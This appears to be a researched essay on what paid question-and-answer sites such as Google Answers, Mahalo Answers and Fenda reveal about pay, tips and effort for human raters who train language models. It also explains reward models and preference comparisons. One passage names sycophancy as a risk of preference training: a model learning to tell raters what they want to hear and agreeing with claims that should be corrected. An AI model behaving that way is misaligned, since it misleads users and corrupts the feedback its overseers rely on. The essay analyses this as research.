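# What paid question-and-answer sites show about incentives for human feedback raters

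## How paid answer sites worked and how AI companies buy human judgements

On a paid question-and-answer site, one person, the asker, offers money for an answer, and another, the answerer, earns it by supplying one. Google ran the best-studied example, Google Answers, from 2002 to 2006. Mahalo Answers in the United States and Fenda in China came later, with different rules. Economists and computer scientists studied these sites because each left a record of prices, answers and ratings that outsiders could collect. A few researchers also posted questions themselves to test the effects of a higher price or a promised tip.

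AI companies now buy something similar. They pay people, called raters or annotators, to judge the responses of language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), and they train the models on those judgements. In both markets the buyer pays a stranger for mental work and cannot easily tell how carefully the stranger did it. How far findings from the answer sites apply to raters depends on the details of both arrangements, some of which weaken the comparison.

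### Google Answers

Google first tried selling answers in August 2001, when its staff emailed replies for a flat $3. That service lasted about a day, according to *Information for Sale*, the freelance librarian Jessamyn West's (2002) account of working for its successor, Google Answers. Google Answers opened in April 2002 and used outside contractors to answer questions. In *Knowledge Market Design*, a field experiment on the site, Chen, Ho and Kim (2008) report that askers set a price between $2 and $200 for each question and paid a $0.50 listing fee, which Google kept even if nobody answered. If someone did answer, they received 75% of the price and Google received 25%.

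Only contractors whom Google had approved, called Researchers, could give official answers. To become one, West wrote a letter about her background, answered some sample questions (one asked for the films in which Elvis Presley plays a character who dies) and signed a contract. Google vouched for its Researchers' skill at searching, but not for their knowledge of any subject. Anyone else with a login could post unpaid comments, and had some reason to write good ones because Google said it would recruit new Researchers from among the commenters.

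To answer a question, an answerer had to lock it first, which kept other answerers out. The lock lasted one hour in the early months and two from July 2002. By the time of Chen and colleagues' experiment in 2005, it lasted four hours for questions under $100 and eight hours for higher-priced ones, after which other answerers could lock the question if it was still unanswered. The lock spared answerers from finishing an hour's research only to find that somebody else had posted first, but it also made them race to claim questions. As the number of answerers outgrew the supply of questions, West saw colleagues lock a question before checking whether they could answer it.

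After an answer was posted, the asker could rate it from one to five stars and add a tip. *Earnings and Ratings at Google Answers* (Edelman, 2004) notes that Google took no commission on tips. A dissatisfied asker could also request a refund. According to Internet News' *Google Selling Answers*, askers at launch could first have the question posted again and then, if the second answer was no better, reclaim everything except the listing fee. Answerers at that stage kept their money even when the asker got a refund. Google soon changed this so that answerers lost the fee if its staff judged their work unacceptable. The site displayed each answerer's average rating, number of answers, number of refunds and full list of past answers with their stars. Google could end an answerer's contract over too many low ratings.

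Google also published advice on what to pay. A $2 to $5 question should need only a single link or fact, a $20 to $50 question would typically take at least half an hour, and $200 would buy four hours or more of thorough research. The rules didn't require answerers to work for these lengths of time, and Edelman notes that neither the asker nor Google could see how long anyone had worked. Edelman used the time between question and answer to estimate that beginners earned about $7.61 an hour. That figure is probably too low, because it counts the time before the answerer noticed the question. West made $176 in four to six weeks.

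Answerers could ignore a question, and they often did. Chen and colleagues cite other researchers' count of 77,675 questions posted between June 2002 and October 2004, of which 37,971 received an official answer. Because answerers had this choice, a price can change which questions get answered and by whom without changing how well any one person works. Economists call this a selection effect, and in their later studies of the site it is easy to mistake for an effect on effort.

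### Mahalo Answers and Fenda

Mahalo Answers opened in December 2008 and dropped both the screening and the lock. Any member could answer a question once, and several members could answer the same one. Askers could offer a reward or ask for free. Those who offered a reward had a few days to choose the best answer, whose writer received the money, or to declare that there was no best answer and take the money back. If the asker did neither, other members could vote. Members who had earned more than 40 Mahalo dollars, which cost one US dollar each, could exchange them for cash after the site took 25%. For *Why Pay?*, Hsieh, Kraut and Hudson collected 22,205 public questions and 71,091 answers from the site's first months, about three answers per question.

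When a site pays only one of several people who answer, each question becomes a small contest, and the others earn nothing unless they receive a tip. The stakes were low on Mahalo Answers, where the average paid question offered around $2.50, compared with $20.90 on Google Answers.

On Fenda, a Chinese phone app that opened in May 2016, the answerer set the price instead of the asker. Jan, Wang and colleagues describe how the app worked in *Pay-per-Question*. The asker picked a particular person, often a doctor, entrepreneur or film star whose identity Fenda had verified, and paid that person's price. The answerer recorded a one-minute audio reply. If no reply came within 48 hours, the asker got the money back. Other users could listen for one yuan (about $0.14), which the asker and the answerer split evenly. Fenda kept 10% of whatever a user made.

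An asker on Fenda could therefore make a profit if enough strangers paid to hear the answer. This was probably rare with an ordinary expert. Experts charged $2.90 on average, and the asker kept about six cents per listener after Fenda's commission, so the asker needed about 46 listeners to break even. The average expert answer drew 27. By contrast, Sicong Wang, a billionaire's son, charged $500 an answer and drew more than 9,000 listeners each time.

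| | Google Answers | Mahalo Answers | Fenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the price | Asker, $2 to $200 | Asker, from $1, or nothing | Answerer |
| Who could answer | One approved Researcher | Any member, several per question | The person the asker chose |
| What triggered payment | An answer that survived any refund request | Selection as best answer | A reply within 48 hours |
| Extra income | Tips | Tips | Listeners' fees |
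| Site's share | 25% of the price, plus $0.50 | 25% at cash-out | 10% of earnings |

The asker's satisfaction mattered most on Mahalo Answers, where it determined who got paid. On Google Answers, askers showed how satisfied they were through refund requests, star ratings and tips. Fenda's payment rule hardly depended on satisfaction, since a poor reply within two days earned the same fee as a good one.

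### From a comparison to a trained assistant

Training on human feedback begins with a language model that already writes fluently. The developer gives the model a prompt, a question or request that a user might type, and has it write two responses. A rater reads both and chooses the better one. This choice is called a preference comparison, and a developer collects many thousands of them.

Raters follow the developer's written instructions as well as their own taste. These instructions are usually long and secret, but OpenAI released those for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, describes pages of guidance on how to rank responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The form of the question also varies. Raters for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to prefer one response, while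 the public comparison site now called Arena has allowed ties.

The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r. The standard link between these numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a poor response still gets credit for beating a terrible one. Lambert reports that most developers also reduce each judgement to a chosen and a rejected response, which discards anything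 the rater said about how much better the chosen one was.

In the last step, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Raters don't read most of the responses at this stage. The reward model scores them instead, so any biases it learned from the raters are passed on to the assistant.

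Some of the data comes from unpaid users. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two responses side by side and asked which they prefer, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs up is a satisfaction rating, like an asker's stars, because it comes from the person who wanted the answer.

### What automatic checks and AI judges have taken over

Developers have cut back most on raters where a program can check the model's answers. Code passes its tests or fails them, and a mathematical answer is right or wrong, so developers can reward the model directly instead of asking raters to compare responses. In a 2026 lecture, Lambert says that most training after the initial stage has had some such notion of correctness, and that developers use preferences when there is no right answer. Developers can also produce some preference data without raters. For example, a prompt might ask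 for a description of the ocean all in lower case. A developer can generate one response with the lower-case instruction and one without it, then use a few lines of code to confirm which one obeys it, without paying anyone to label the pair. Lambert says that in narrow areas like this, such pairs can work better than pairs that someone has judged for quality.

AI judges, language models that score other models' responses, do some of the remaining work. In UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset from 2023, GPT-4 supplied the scores. For professional work such as financial analysis or advertising copy, developers have settled on having an expert write a detailed list of criteria, called a rubric, which an AI judge can then apply to any number of responses. Josh Dzieza described the change in *You Could Be Next*, a 2026 report for The Verge and New York Magazine that also appeared in Chinese,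 as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much practical use, while models kept improving at software engineering, where their work could be tested automatically. AI companies responded by spending billions of dollars on professionals who could write down what counts as good work in their fields.

Developers do not publish how much of their training still relies on human comparisons, and Lambert calls the collection of this data the most opaque part of the process. Suppliers' revenues suggest that human judgement has kept its value while the task has changed. Arena, which sells companies side-by-side comparisons by human users, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, and the firms that supply experts are even larger.

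### How raters find work and what it pays

AI companies mostly hire raters through intermediaries such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. According to Lambert, a typical contract for human data is worth about $500,000, the data arrives in batches, and much of the early work is thrown away while the buyer and vendor decide what they want.

Dzieza's report describes one worker's experience of this arrangement. Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist and content marketer, applied to Mercor and spoke on camera to an AI interviewer. The job offer required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. On her first project, several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal responses and criteria for judging responses. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review. Nobody told her whose model she was training. The project was paused two days after she started,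 and within days a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled. In her next job, which was closer to rating in the older sense, she assessed conversations between a chatbot and its users for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions.

Advertised pay varies widely. Fortune (2026) found Mercor posting rates in January from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, with a claimed average of $86. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys that rate. Most advertised rates are far lower. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), the front page of the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, gave a median of $50 an hour on 5 December across 3,262 advertised rates. These rates cover every kind of AI training work, from transcription to robotics data,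 not just rating. In the same board's *The AI Training Rate Card*, the best-paying platform for law, medicine and finance advertised $300 an hour and the worst $24, so the choice of platform may matter to a rater's income as much as skill does.

An hourly rate is also a poor guide to what anyone takes home. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each per day, or roughly an hour and a half of work at the average rate the company claimed in January. Either most contractors work a few hours a week or many earn well below the average rate.

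Most advertisements for experts offer hourly pay. Payment by the task is the older model, used on marketplaces for small online jobs such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where a buyer can also add a bonus afterwards. Speed can matter even on hourly contracts. According to a passage of Dzieza's report that Longreads reproduces, earning decent money depends on satisfying each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Platforms check the work by having reviewers look at it later and by mixing in gold questions, which are tasks with known answers.

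### Two ways to run the comparison

The more obvious comparison treats the answerer as a rater. Like an asker, the AI company buys mental work at a price it sets and cannot observe the effort behind it. Monitoring software helps somewhat, since it can record that a rater had two responses open for six minutes, but it cannot record whether the rater checked the facts in them. On this reading, the experiments on price, tips and reputation scores are evidence about how to pay raters, and they apply best to raters paid by the task. A Google Answers Researcher earned the same for a question whether it took twenty minutes or three hours, and so had a reason to hurry. A rater paid by the hour lacks that reason unless they are also judged on a productivity metric.

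One can also compare the answerer to the model. An answerer writes for another person, and whether that person is pleased affects what the answerer writes next. A model in training goes through a cruder version of this, with the reward model's score in place of the star rating. In this comparison, the rater corresponds to the asker, who has to be satisfied. The danger is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, especially by agreeing with a claim that should be corrected.

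West describes one such case, in which an asker offered $4 for the exact source of a quotation commonly attributed to a certain author. West searched at length, found nothing to support the attribution, noticed that *Bartlett's*, the standard dictionary of quotations, had dropped the line from its later editions, and reported that nobody could verify it. The asker replied that "attributed" meant the author had said it, and gave her one star out of five. This is only West's side of a single dispute, but West also concluded from the refund rule that answerers had good reason to avoid tricky questions, because the asker was the final judge. An assistant in training cannot avoid tricky questions, because it must respond in some way to every prompt.

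Both comparisons are imperfect. Higher prices on Google Answers worked partly by drawing in people who happened to know the subject. That effect may have no counterpart in rating, because answerers chose their questions, while platforms generally assign raters their tasks. Answerers also worked under public names. Google Answers Researchers used handles, and Google could suspend them for revealing personal details, but every asker could see the record attached to a handle. Fenda's experts had their real reputations at stake. A rater's record usually stays inside the platform, and the user of the finished chatbot never learns who the rater was.

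Askers also differed from raters in that they spent their own money on questions they cared about, whereas a rater often judges responses to someone else's prompt. If we compare the answerer to the model, the asker is more like a chatbot user with a thumbs-up button than a paid rater. An answerer who disliked humouring customers could also refuse or leave, whereas training changes the model itself.

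Finally, answerers wrote text, while raters in the classic arrangement compare responses. The length of a written answer is a rough but usable sign of effort. When Chen and colleagues asked 14 Researchers how long they had worked, the reported times correlated with word count at 0.635. A click on the left-hand response doesn't show how much effort the rater made. The shift to rubrics has restored some evidence of effort, since a professional who spends three hours on an ideal response and a list of criteria produces a document that a reviewer can read, much as a Researcher did in 2003.

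## Whether a higher price bought better answers

Google told askers that a higher price would probably buy more of a Researcher's time, but more time doesn't necessarily produce a better answer. Two field experiments, neither of them large, tested whether higher prices led to better answers and reached opposite conclusions. Part of the disagreement may be due to a selection effect caused by questions that nobody answered.

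### One hundred library questions

Chen and colleagues took 100 real questions from the Internet Public Library, a free service where volunteers answered reference questions. They wanted questions whose answers would improve with extra work, so they began with ones that had taken a library volunteer about an hour. They then had research assistants search for the answers again, and dropped any question that took the assistants less than ten minutes or more than thirty. The final set included questions about the first cookbook published in English, whether noise affects memory, and women's rights in Afghanistan. They estimated that an answerer could spend twenty minutes or five hours on the Afghanistan question.

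Chen and colleagues posted the questions between July and December 2005, usually four a day, one on each of four sets of terms. They posted each question under a new username so that no asker could build a reputation. They expected answerers to respond to a more generous price with more effort and better work, much as people return a favour.

| Terms offered (25 questions each) | Answerer's expected earnings | Answers analysed |
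|---|---|---|
| $20 | $15.56 | 17 |
| $30 | $23.06 | 23 |
| $20 plus a certain $10 tip | $25.00 | 18 |
| $20 plus a $10 tip for a satisfactory answer | $21.80 | 17 |

The earnings exclude Google's 25% cut of the price, which did not apply to tips. For the two fixed prices, they also include about 56 cents for the chance of an unpromised tip, since 16.2% of answers in the site's archive had received one. The $21.80 is probably too low, because Chen and colleagues seem to have spread the 17 tips they paid over all 25 questions, including those that nobody answered. Those who answered almost always got the tip, so they could expect close to $25.

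In all, 76 questions received an answer, four of them only after a second posting. Chen and colleagues left out one answer that only referred the asker to other people's comments, which left 75. They measured effort by word count and quality by the median score from a panel of library-science students who did not know the prices. They also had the panel score 125 answers drawn at random from the archive, partly to cover a wider range of prices than $20 to $30.

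### Where the longer answers came from

They concluded that a higher price gets a longer answer but not a better one. The estimates behind this conclusion look different in the experiment and the archive. The figures in brackets are standard errors, which indicate how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. Researchers usually call an effect significant when the estimate is at least about twice its standard error.

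| Sample | Answers | Extra words per extra dollar | Change in quality per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 75 | 7.5 (23.0) | −0.035 (0.035) |
| Archive | 125 | 13.1 (2.5) | −0.000 (0.002) |
| Both | 200 | 12.6 (2.1) | −0.001 (0.002) |

In the experiment, the standard error on length is three times the estimate. The data are consistent with anything from 380 fewer words to 530 more in the average answer when the price rises from $20 to $30. The significant effect on length comes entirely from the archive, where askers chose the prices themselves. Google advised them to offer at least $50 for a complex question in several parts, which needs a long answer whatever the price. We would therefore expect longer answers at higher prices in the archive even if money had no effect on effort.

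The experimental result is consistent with the archive, since 13 words per dollar is well within the experiment's margin of error, but it adds very little evidence. In the abstract of the version published in 2010, Chen and colleagues make the same claim, that a higher price produces significantly longer but not better answers, and present it as evidence of the limits of monetary incentives. The evidence that a higher price causes longer answers is weaker than that wording suggests.

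The quality estimates come from an ordered probit, a regression for ordered outcomes such as a score from one to five. It treats each score as a rough measure of an underlying level of quality, and its coefficients are in standard deviations of the part of that quality the regression can't explain. In the experiment, an extra $10 was associated with a fall of 0.35 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 1.0 to a rise of about 0.3. This is reasonable evidence against a large improvement, but it is consistent with a modest improvement or a substantial decline. With an estimate this imprecise, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was close to a full standard deviation.

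It also tested only one step in price, from $20 to $30, so it doesn't show whether paying $20 instead of $3, or $200 instead of $30, gets a better answer. The archive covers those prices and shows no improvement in quality either, but it has the same problem here as with length. If $200 questions are harder than $5 questions, equal scores could mean that the extra money bought just enough extra work to make up for the difficulty.

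Two choices in the analysis may also have hidden a benefit of higher prices. First, the regressions cover only questions that received an answer, and more of the $30 questions did. If the extra $10 persuaded answerers to attempt some awkward questions they would have ignored at $20, the answered $30 questions were harder on average. Second, the regressions hold constant the answerer's past rating, which did predict quality. If a higher price attracts better-rated answerers who write better answers, the asker gains from paying more, but the gain would appear as an effect of the rating rather than the price.

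### The experiment that found the opposite

Harper, Raban and colleagues (2008), in *Predictors of answer quality in online Q&A sites*, compared answers from Google Answers with those from free sites and library reference services. They found that Google Answers usually gave better answers than the free sites, and that paying more there led to better outcomes.

A University of Minnesota press release, *Study finds you get what you pay for with online Q&A sites* (2008), describes how the researchers posted 126 questions across the sites, on subjects from barbecued spare ribs to the first actress to speak in a film with sound. A panel judged the answers. The best came from Google Answers at $10 or more, and were long and detailed, with many links. At $3, Google Answers did about as well as Yahoo! Answers, which was free and open to anyone. Yahoo! Answers did better than reference librarians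 and a site where users put questions to a single expert.

The results may conflict partly because the studies tested different prices. Harper and colleagues had a $3 condition, and the improvement described in the press release is between answers at $3 and answers at $10 or more. Chen and colleagues' lowest price was $20. According to Google's guidance, $3 bought a single link or fact and $20 bought at least half an hour's work, so both results could be right if most of the benefit of paying more comes below $20.

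Chen and colleagues offered two other explanations. The first was that their judges had trained in library work, while those in the Minnesota experiment were undergraduates studying English. People who aren't information professionals tend to give longer answers higher scores, so the undergraduates may have been scoring effort rather than quality. This is plausible, especially because the winning answers were long. But the panels were more alike than this suggests. Seven of Chen and colleagues' sixteen judges had English degrees, so if background made the difference, it must have been the library training.

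Their other explanation concerns the unpaid comments that any user could add. The Minnesota judges scored the official answer and the comments together, whereas Chen and colleagues' panel scored the official answer alone. Chen and colleagues argue that an estimate of the price's effect should exclude comments, since only the official answerer was paid.

That is a fair point about method, but it doesn't explain the result very well. Other researchers counted 77,675 questions on the site between June 2002 and October 2004, and 21,828 of them had comments but no official answer. A cheap question that Researchers ignored could still get a decent score from its comments, which would narrow the gap between cheap and expensive questions. Comments would widen the gap only if expensive questions attracted more or better ones, which might happen if a high price makes people look. On Taskcn, a Chinese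 site where people competed for rewards, tasks with higher rewards drew more views, though not more entries.

### Counting the questions nobody answered

Jeon, Kim and Chen (2010), in *Re-examining price as a predictor of answer quality*, went back to the question of price with two of the original Google Answers experimenters on the team. The two findings are easier to reconcile if we separate two benefits that an asker might get from a higher price. Somebody may be more likely to answer, and the answer may be better. What an asker can expect on posting a question depends on both:

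expected quality = chance of an answer × average quality of the answers given

The formula gives an unanswered question a value of zero. An experimenter who counts unanswered questions as failures therefore estimates the whole product, which is the chance of getting an answer multiplied by the average quality of the answers given. Chen and colleagues left unanswered questions out of their regressions, so they estimated only the average quality.

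In their own data, 17 of the 25 questions posted at $20 (68%) produced an answer they could analyse, compared with 23 of 25 (92%) at $30. Suppose every answer at either price is worth 4 points out of 5, and a question without one scores zero. Posting a question at $20 would then yield 2.7 points on average and posting it at $30 would yield 3.7, about a third more, even though the answers themselves are no better.

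With so few questions, this gap could be luck. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. The questions with promised tips suggest it was more than luck, or at least that the posted price was what mattered. They were also listed at $20 and did no better than the plain $20 questions, with 18 and 17 usable answers, even though the certain tip made them worth more to an answerer than a $30 question.

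The archive gives less support for an effect of price. Answerers took up 38% of questions priced at $5 or less, 36% of those between $10 and $25, and 46% of those above $100. The rise is small for such a large difference in price, but again the expensive questions were probably harder. Difficulty clearly mattered. Chen and colleagues had screened their questions to make sure that an answer existed, and 76% of them were answered, compared with 35% of archived questions priced between $20 and $40.

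A market can also raise average quality by discouraging bad answers. Hsieh and Counts (2009) built *mimir*, a question-and-answer service for quick exchanges, and compared a version with a market to one without. The market reduced the number of unimportant questions and low-quality answers, so average quality could rise without anyone working harder. It may also have driven out the sociable questions that help keep a community going. A company that buys ratings doesn't need sociable questions, but the average quality of its ratings could rise in the same way if careless raters left.

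### When several people can answer

Mahalo Answers let several members answer the same question, so the price could affect the number of answers as well as their length and quality. Hsieh and colleagues randomly sampled 400 paid questions and sorted them into three groups: 235 offering $1, 104 offering $2 or $3, and 61 offering more. Askers chose the prices and offered more for difficult questions, so the researchers had Mechanical Turk workers score each question for difficulty, sincerity and other characteristics, and included the scores in their regressions.

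Questions that offered $2 or more got longer answers than $1 questions, but it is unclear how much longer. The regression predicts the logarithm of answer length, and its coefficients are 0.22 for the middle group and 0.25 for the top group. Hsieh and colleagues interpret these as 22% to 25% longer answers. But they state in a footnote that they used base-10 logarithms. If so, the answers were 66% to 78% longer, since 10^0.22 is 1.66 and 10^0.25 is 1.78.

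The footnote is probably wrong. The same dataset includes the logarithm of what each asker had earned by answering questions, which has a mean of 1.57 and a standard deviation of 2.00. Because this variable can't fall below zero, a spread that wide around a mean that low requires at least one value of 4.1 or more. In base 10, at least one asker would have earned more than $13,000 on the site, but all the paid questions posted in those months offered only about $14,000 in total. In natural logarithms, a value of 4.1 means about $60, which is believable. If answer length was also in natural logarithms, the better-paid answers were 25% to 28% longer, close to what Hsieh and colleagues wrote.

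Offering $2 or $3 instead of $1 made no difference to the number of answers. The top group received 25% more answers than the $1 questions did, and 33% more from members whose past answers had above-average ratings. The difference between paid and free questions was larger (4.2 answers against 2.2), but the site showed paid questions near the top of its home page and users had to scroll down to see the free ones. Hsieh and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing paid questions only with each other.

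Questions that offered more than $1 were 8 to 13 percentage points more likely than $1 questions to get a best answer that the asker rated "good" or higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. For questions that offered $2 to $3, the odds of such a rating could have been anywhere from slightly lower than for $1 questions to four times as high. Askers' ratings are also a poor measure of answer quality, as Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge. Many askers gave none, and those who paid more may have been harder to please or more eager to believe that they had spent their money well.

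Hsieh and colleagues suggest that a higher price attracts more good answerers without improving the best single answer. This would explain why the Google Answers experiment that looked only at the official answer found no benefit, while the one that scored everything posted did. The explanation fits their data, though one would normally expect the best answer to improve too when more good answerers take part. With only 61 questions in the top group, they could easily have missed a modest improvement in the best answer.

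### Length as a way of showing effort

If answerers did put more work into better-paid questions, it is odd that their answers were longer but no better. Chen and colleagues conjecture that answerers wanted to look as though they had earned the money. They suppose that askers judge a fair price by both the quality of an answer and the effort behind it. An answerer who can't improve an answer further can still lengthen it to show the asker effort, even when the added paragraphs are of little use.

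Google told askers in its pricing advice that the price would affect the answer's length and detail, the number of sources the Researcher consulted and the amount of analysis. A less strategic explanation, then, is that an answerer who wrote 800 words for $50 and 200 for $5 was just supplying what Google had advertised. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from word counts, but they make different predictions about an answerer who finds a complete answer in two sentences. If the conjecture is right, that answerer will pad a $50 answer more than a $5 one.

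Both accounts also rely on word count as a measure of effort, and the evidence for that comes from the 14 answerers who reported how long they had worked. With so few people, the true correlation between length and time could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.87. Some of the extra length at higher prices might not reflect extra work, since an answerer can paste in a long passage from a web page in seconds.

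Raters who must explain their choices in writing can pad those explanations, which isn't possible when they only click on the better response. If explanations get longer after a buyer raises pay, the buyer should check whether the choices have also become more accurate before concluding that the money was well spent.

### What higher pay does in crowd work

Small online tasks resemble rating more closely than research questions do, because the worker gets a standard task from a buyer and has less room to choose. *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* describes the best-known result, from Mason and Watts (2009), who varied the pay for tasks such as putting images in order and finding words in a jumble of letters. Better-paid workers did more tasks but did not do them better.

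Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to judge an amount against the first figure one sees. Workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they didn't feel generously paid and had no more reason to take care than workers who were paid less. If that is right, it undermines the idea that people repay a higher price with better work. Mason and Watts also found that workers who had to complete a quota to be paid did better work, for less money, than those who earned a set amount for each piece.

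Anchoring should matter less when a worker can see the pay change. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports two experiments with bonuses for good performance on Mechanical Turk. The size of the bonus alone had no effect on quality or effort. But workers who did two similar tasks in a row worked harder and better if the bonus rose on the second task, and less hard and less well if it fell. If raters respond the same way, cutting their pay between projects would be riskier than paying a low rate from the start. It is less clear how long a raise would help, since after a month a rater may see the new rate as normal.

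Other experiments have found that pay can improve work when the buyer can check it against a correct answer. That condition is hard to meet for preference comparisons, which developers use most where there is no correct answer. Recent research on raters has also focused on what pay should depend on. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) had earlier studied bonuses for accurate work on Mechanical Turk in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) examines how to monitor and reward people who make preference comparisons, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) offered 90 such raters a bonus for getting every gold question right. An experiment on the level of pay would instead give raters the same comparisons at different flat rates, with no bonus, and compare the accuracy of their choices.

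### What a rise in rater pay might buy

The evidence from answer sites is most encouraging on whether higher pay attracts more people. If a developer can't find enough tax lawyers to judge tax advice at $50 an hour, offering $150 will probably bring in more of them, and the judgements should improve because lawyers would be making them. The developer would still have to check that they were lawyers, because openly advertising a high rate would also attract unqualified people. Google had approved its Researchers before they saw any prices, so a $30 question could not attract people who had never passed a test.

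There is much less reason to expect higher pay to improve the work of raters who already have the job. Platforms assign most tasks, so a higher rate can't lead a rater to pick up a question that would otherwise go unanswered. If raters are paid by the task, a higher rate may even encourage them to rush. A rater who earns $1 per comparison and spends six minutes on each makes $10 an hour. Cutting the time to three minutes adds another $10 an hour. If the buyer raises the payment to $1.50, the same shortcut adds $15 an hour.

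Higher pay also makes a job more worth keeping, which gives a rater a reason to be careful if careless work leads to dismissal. Google's Researchers could be dismissed if the ratings they received were too low. On a rating platform, this threat works only if someone can recognise a careless comparison. Otherwise, a well-paid rater who clicks at random is no more likely to be dismissed than one who reads both responses.

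None of this supports paying very little. The Minnesota experiment found a clear difference between $3 and $10 or more, and the failure to find one between $20 and $30 is not evidence about raters paid $10 an hour. But a buyer who already pays enough to attract qualified people could spend extra money on second judgements instead of higher pay. A 50% raise costs as much as having a second person judge half of the comparisons at the old rate. Unlike a raise, the second judgements would at least show the buyer where raters disagree.

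## Tips and bonuses paid after the work is seen

A price set in advance can't depend on how good the work turns out to be. On Google Answers, an answerer who had locked a $30 question would earn the same $22.50 for a careful answer as for one just good enough to avoid a refund request. Refunds were rare, at 182 out of 57,833 answers. Askers could pay more for better work by tipping after they read the answer, but they could also choose not to tip.

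### Why a selfish asker would never tip

Economists treat tipping as an exchange in three stages. The asker sets a price, the answerer chooses how hard to work, and the asker sees the result and decides whether to tip. A tip can't improve an answer the asker already has, so a selfish asker who doesn't plan to come back won't tip. A selfish answerer foresees this and makes the minimum effort.

Askers and answerers can both lose when tips are optional. Suppose an extra hour of research is worth $25 to the asker, and the answerer would happily do it for $10. A $10 tip would leave both better off, but the answerer can't make the asker pay it, so may not do the research.

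Askers may still tip for two reasons. Some people repay good work even at a cost to themselves. Economists call this reciprocity, and they call a trade that relies on it a gift exchange. A selfish asker with more questions to come may also tip to build a reputation, so that answerers work hard next time.

Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2005), in *Fairness and Contract Design*, tested whether reciprocity is enough without reputation. They anonymously paired students in Munich as employer and worker, with a new partner in each of ten rounds. The worker chose an effort level from 1 to 10. Each extra unit brought the employer 10 tokens and cost the worker between 1 and 4. Employers could either offer a wage and announce a bonus they didn't have to pay, or spend 10 tokens on a one-in-three chance of catching a worker who fell short and fining them up to 13 tokens.

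Employers chose the bonus over the fine in 202 of 230 offers. Effort was generally above 5 with the bonus and 2 to 3 with the threat of a fine. If everyone were selfish, effort would be 1 with the bonus and 4 with the fine. Employers made an average profit of 27 tokens with the bonus and an average loss of 9 with the fine.

The fine may have done badly for reasons largely unrelated to the merits of bonuses. Only 5 of the 28 contracts with fines specified an effort low enough for the fine to enforce. Karakostas, Sonntag and Zizzo (2015) also point out that workers may have seen the threat of a fine as hostile and shirked in response.

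Paying generously in advance worked much less well. In sessions without the bonus option, an extra 10 tokens of wages was associated with only 0.4 units more effort, worth 4 tokens to the employer. Similarly, someone who posts a high price on an answer site may pay more without getting a much better answer.

### Who tipped on Google Answers

For *Social Preferences?* (2009), Regner collected the site's whole archive of 146,656 questions. Google introduced tips in October 2002, six months after the site opened. From then on, askers tipped 12,109 of 51,445 answers (23.5%), and the median tip was $5.

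People who only ever posted one question tipped 14.9% of the time, compared with about 27% for those who posted three to nine questions and 34.9% for those who posted ten or more. Regner takes the one-time askers' tips as evidence of reciprocity, since they had no later question for which a good reputation could help them. Regner attributes the extra tipping by frequent users to concern for reputation.

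The second inference is less secure, because people who tip may already differ from those who don't. Regner's figures imply that about 25% of askers who went on to post more questions had tipped on their first answered question. They may have tipped because they planned to ask again, or they may have been more generous or more pleased with the service and come back for that reason.

The closure of the site offered a better test. Once Google had announced that it would stop taking questions, a reputation for tipping was no longer useful, so anyone who had tipped only to build one should have stopped. Among promptly answered questions from this period, repeat askers still tipped 44% of the time, and 31% of the time when the question was their last. The 31% comes from 8 tips on 26 questions, too small a sample to show much about how many askers had been tipping strategically. Mapping Ignorance's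 *A field experiment on social preferences using Google Answers* summarises a later version of the study, in which 38% of the heaviest users always tipped after a good answer, 35% stopped tipping at their last question and 27% gave negligible tips.

Longer answers were only slightly more likely to earn a tip. In one of Regner's regressions, doubling the number of words per dollar from its average of 52 raised the chance of a tip by about one percentage point, while answering a follow-up request raised it by more than six points. Answerers who wanted a tip seem to have had a better chance of getting one by replying to a follow-up than by writing a longer initial answer.

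### Whether answerers worked harder for known tippers

Answerers could see an asker's tipping record only by entering the asker's name in the site's search form and looking through the earlier questions. Regner tested whether answerers used this information by relating their effort, measured as the number of words divided by the price, to the share of previous answers that the asker had tipped.

The record made a difference only after several questions. According to the regression, the gap in words per dollar between an asker who had always tipped and one who never had was

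−5.5 + 4.4 × log(question number)

With natural logarithms, the gap is close to zero around the fourth question and reaches 4.6 words per dollar by the tenth, or about 90 extra words for a $20 question. Answerers would plausibly trust a longer record more. But Regner could not assign tipping records at random, and people who tip regularly may also ask clearer questions or be more pleasant to work for.

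Regner also compares answers that got a tip with those that didn't. On an asker's first question, when answerers had no record of the asker to consult, tipped answers had about 10 more words per dollar than untipped ones. The difference grew to 19 for the second to ninth questions and 22 after that. Regner concludes that answerers were saving their effort for likely tippers. The same pattern would also appear if experienced askers had become choosier about which answers to tip.

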